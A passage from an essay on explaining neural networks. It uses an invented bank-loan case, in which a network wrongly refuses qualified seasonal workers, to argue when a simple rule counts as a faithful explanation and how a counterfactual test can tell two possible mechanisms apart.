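In an invented case, a bank uses a network to decide on 10,000 loan applications. The right decision is to approve people whose debt payments are below 40% of their income over the year and to refuse everyone else. The network refuses all 125 seasonal workers who apply in the off-season, although 100 of them qualify, and decides every other application correctly. One of the 100 earned €24,000 over the year but only €500 last month, and pays €600 a month towards debts. Those payments come to 30% of the year's income, so the bank should have approved the loan.

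Researchers now offer the 40% rule as an explanation of the network. The rule is right every time and the network is right 99% of the time, so they agree on 99% of applications. Among the 125 seasonal workers, they agree on only 25, or 20%.

At least two quite different networks could have made these decisions:

- **Network A** compares debt payments with last month's income. For people with steady pay, this gives the same percentage as the yearly figures. For the worker in the example, it gives 120%.
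- **Network B** correctly calculates the percentage for the whole year, but a separate component refuses any seasonal worker who applies in the off-season.

The defence works well for Network B. The extra component only causes errors, apart from refusing 25 people who don't qualify anyway. Without it, the network would decide all 10,000 applications correctly, and the 40% rule accurately describes how the rest of the network decides.

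The second premise of the argument is false for Network A. No part of the network only causes errors, because the step that uses last month's income also produces all the correct decisions. The 40% rule describes a calculation over the year that Network A never makes. Like the child's "goed", the errors come from the network's usual method.

Accuracy and fidelity are the same for both networks, so researchers can't use them to tell which one the bank has. But they can find out by raising the worker's income for last month to €2,000 and leaving the yearly total unchanged. Network A then approves the loan, while Network B still refuses it.

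Even if the bank has Network B, the 40% rule is a legitimate idealisation only for some purposes. A developer who knows that the rule doesn't cover seasonal workers can use it to understand how the network treats people with steady pay. It is no use to the worker who was refused, because by that rule the bank should have approved the loan. For a regulator checking for unfair treatment, it could be worse than no explanation, since it makes the network look fair. Adding that the network departs from the rule 1% of the time would be enough if the errors were random, but here it would hide the fact that the network refuses every qualified seasonal worker.

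The worker might also ask how to get a loan next time. Advice to apply again in the busy season would work with either network, but it wouldn't reveal why the first application failed. Sullivan accepts that such advice may leave out the main reason for a decision, as long as the applicant understands that it isn't meant to explain the decision.

In this case, a faithful account would hardly be more complicated than the 40% rule. For Network A, researchers only need to replace the year's income with last month's. For Network B, they need to add one exception, for seasonal workers in the off-season. Either account would be right only 99% of the time, like the network, and would predict all 10,000 of the network's decisions.
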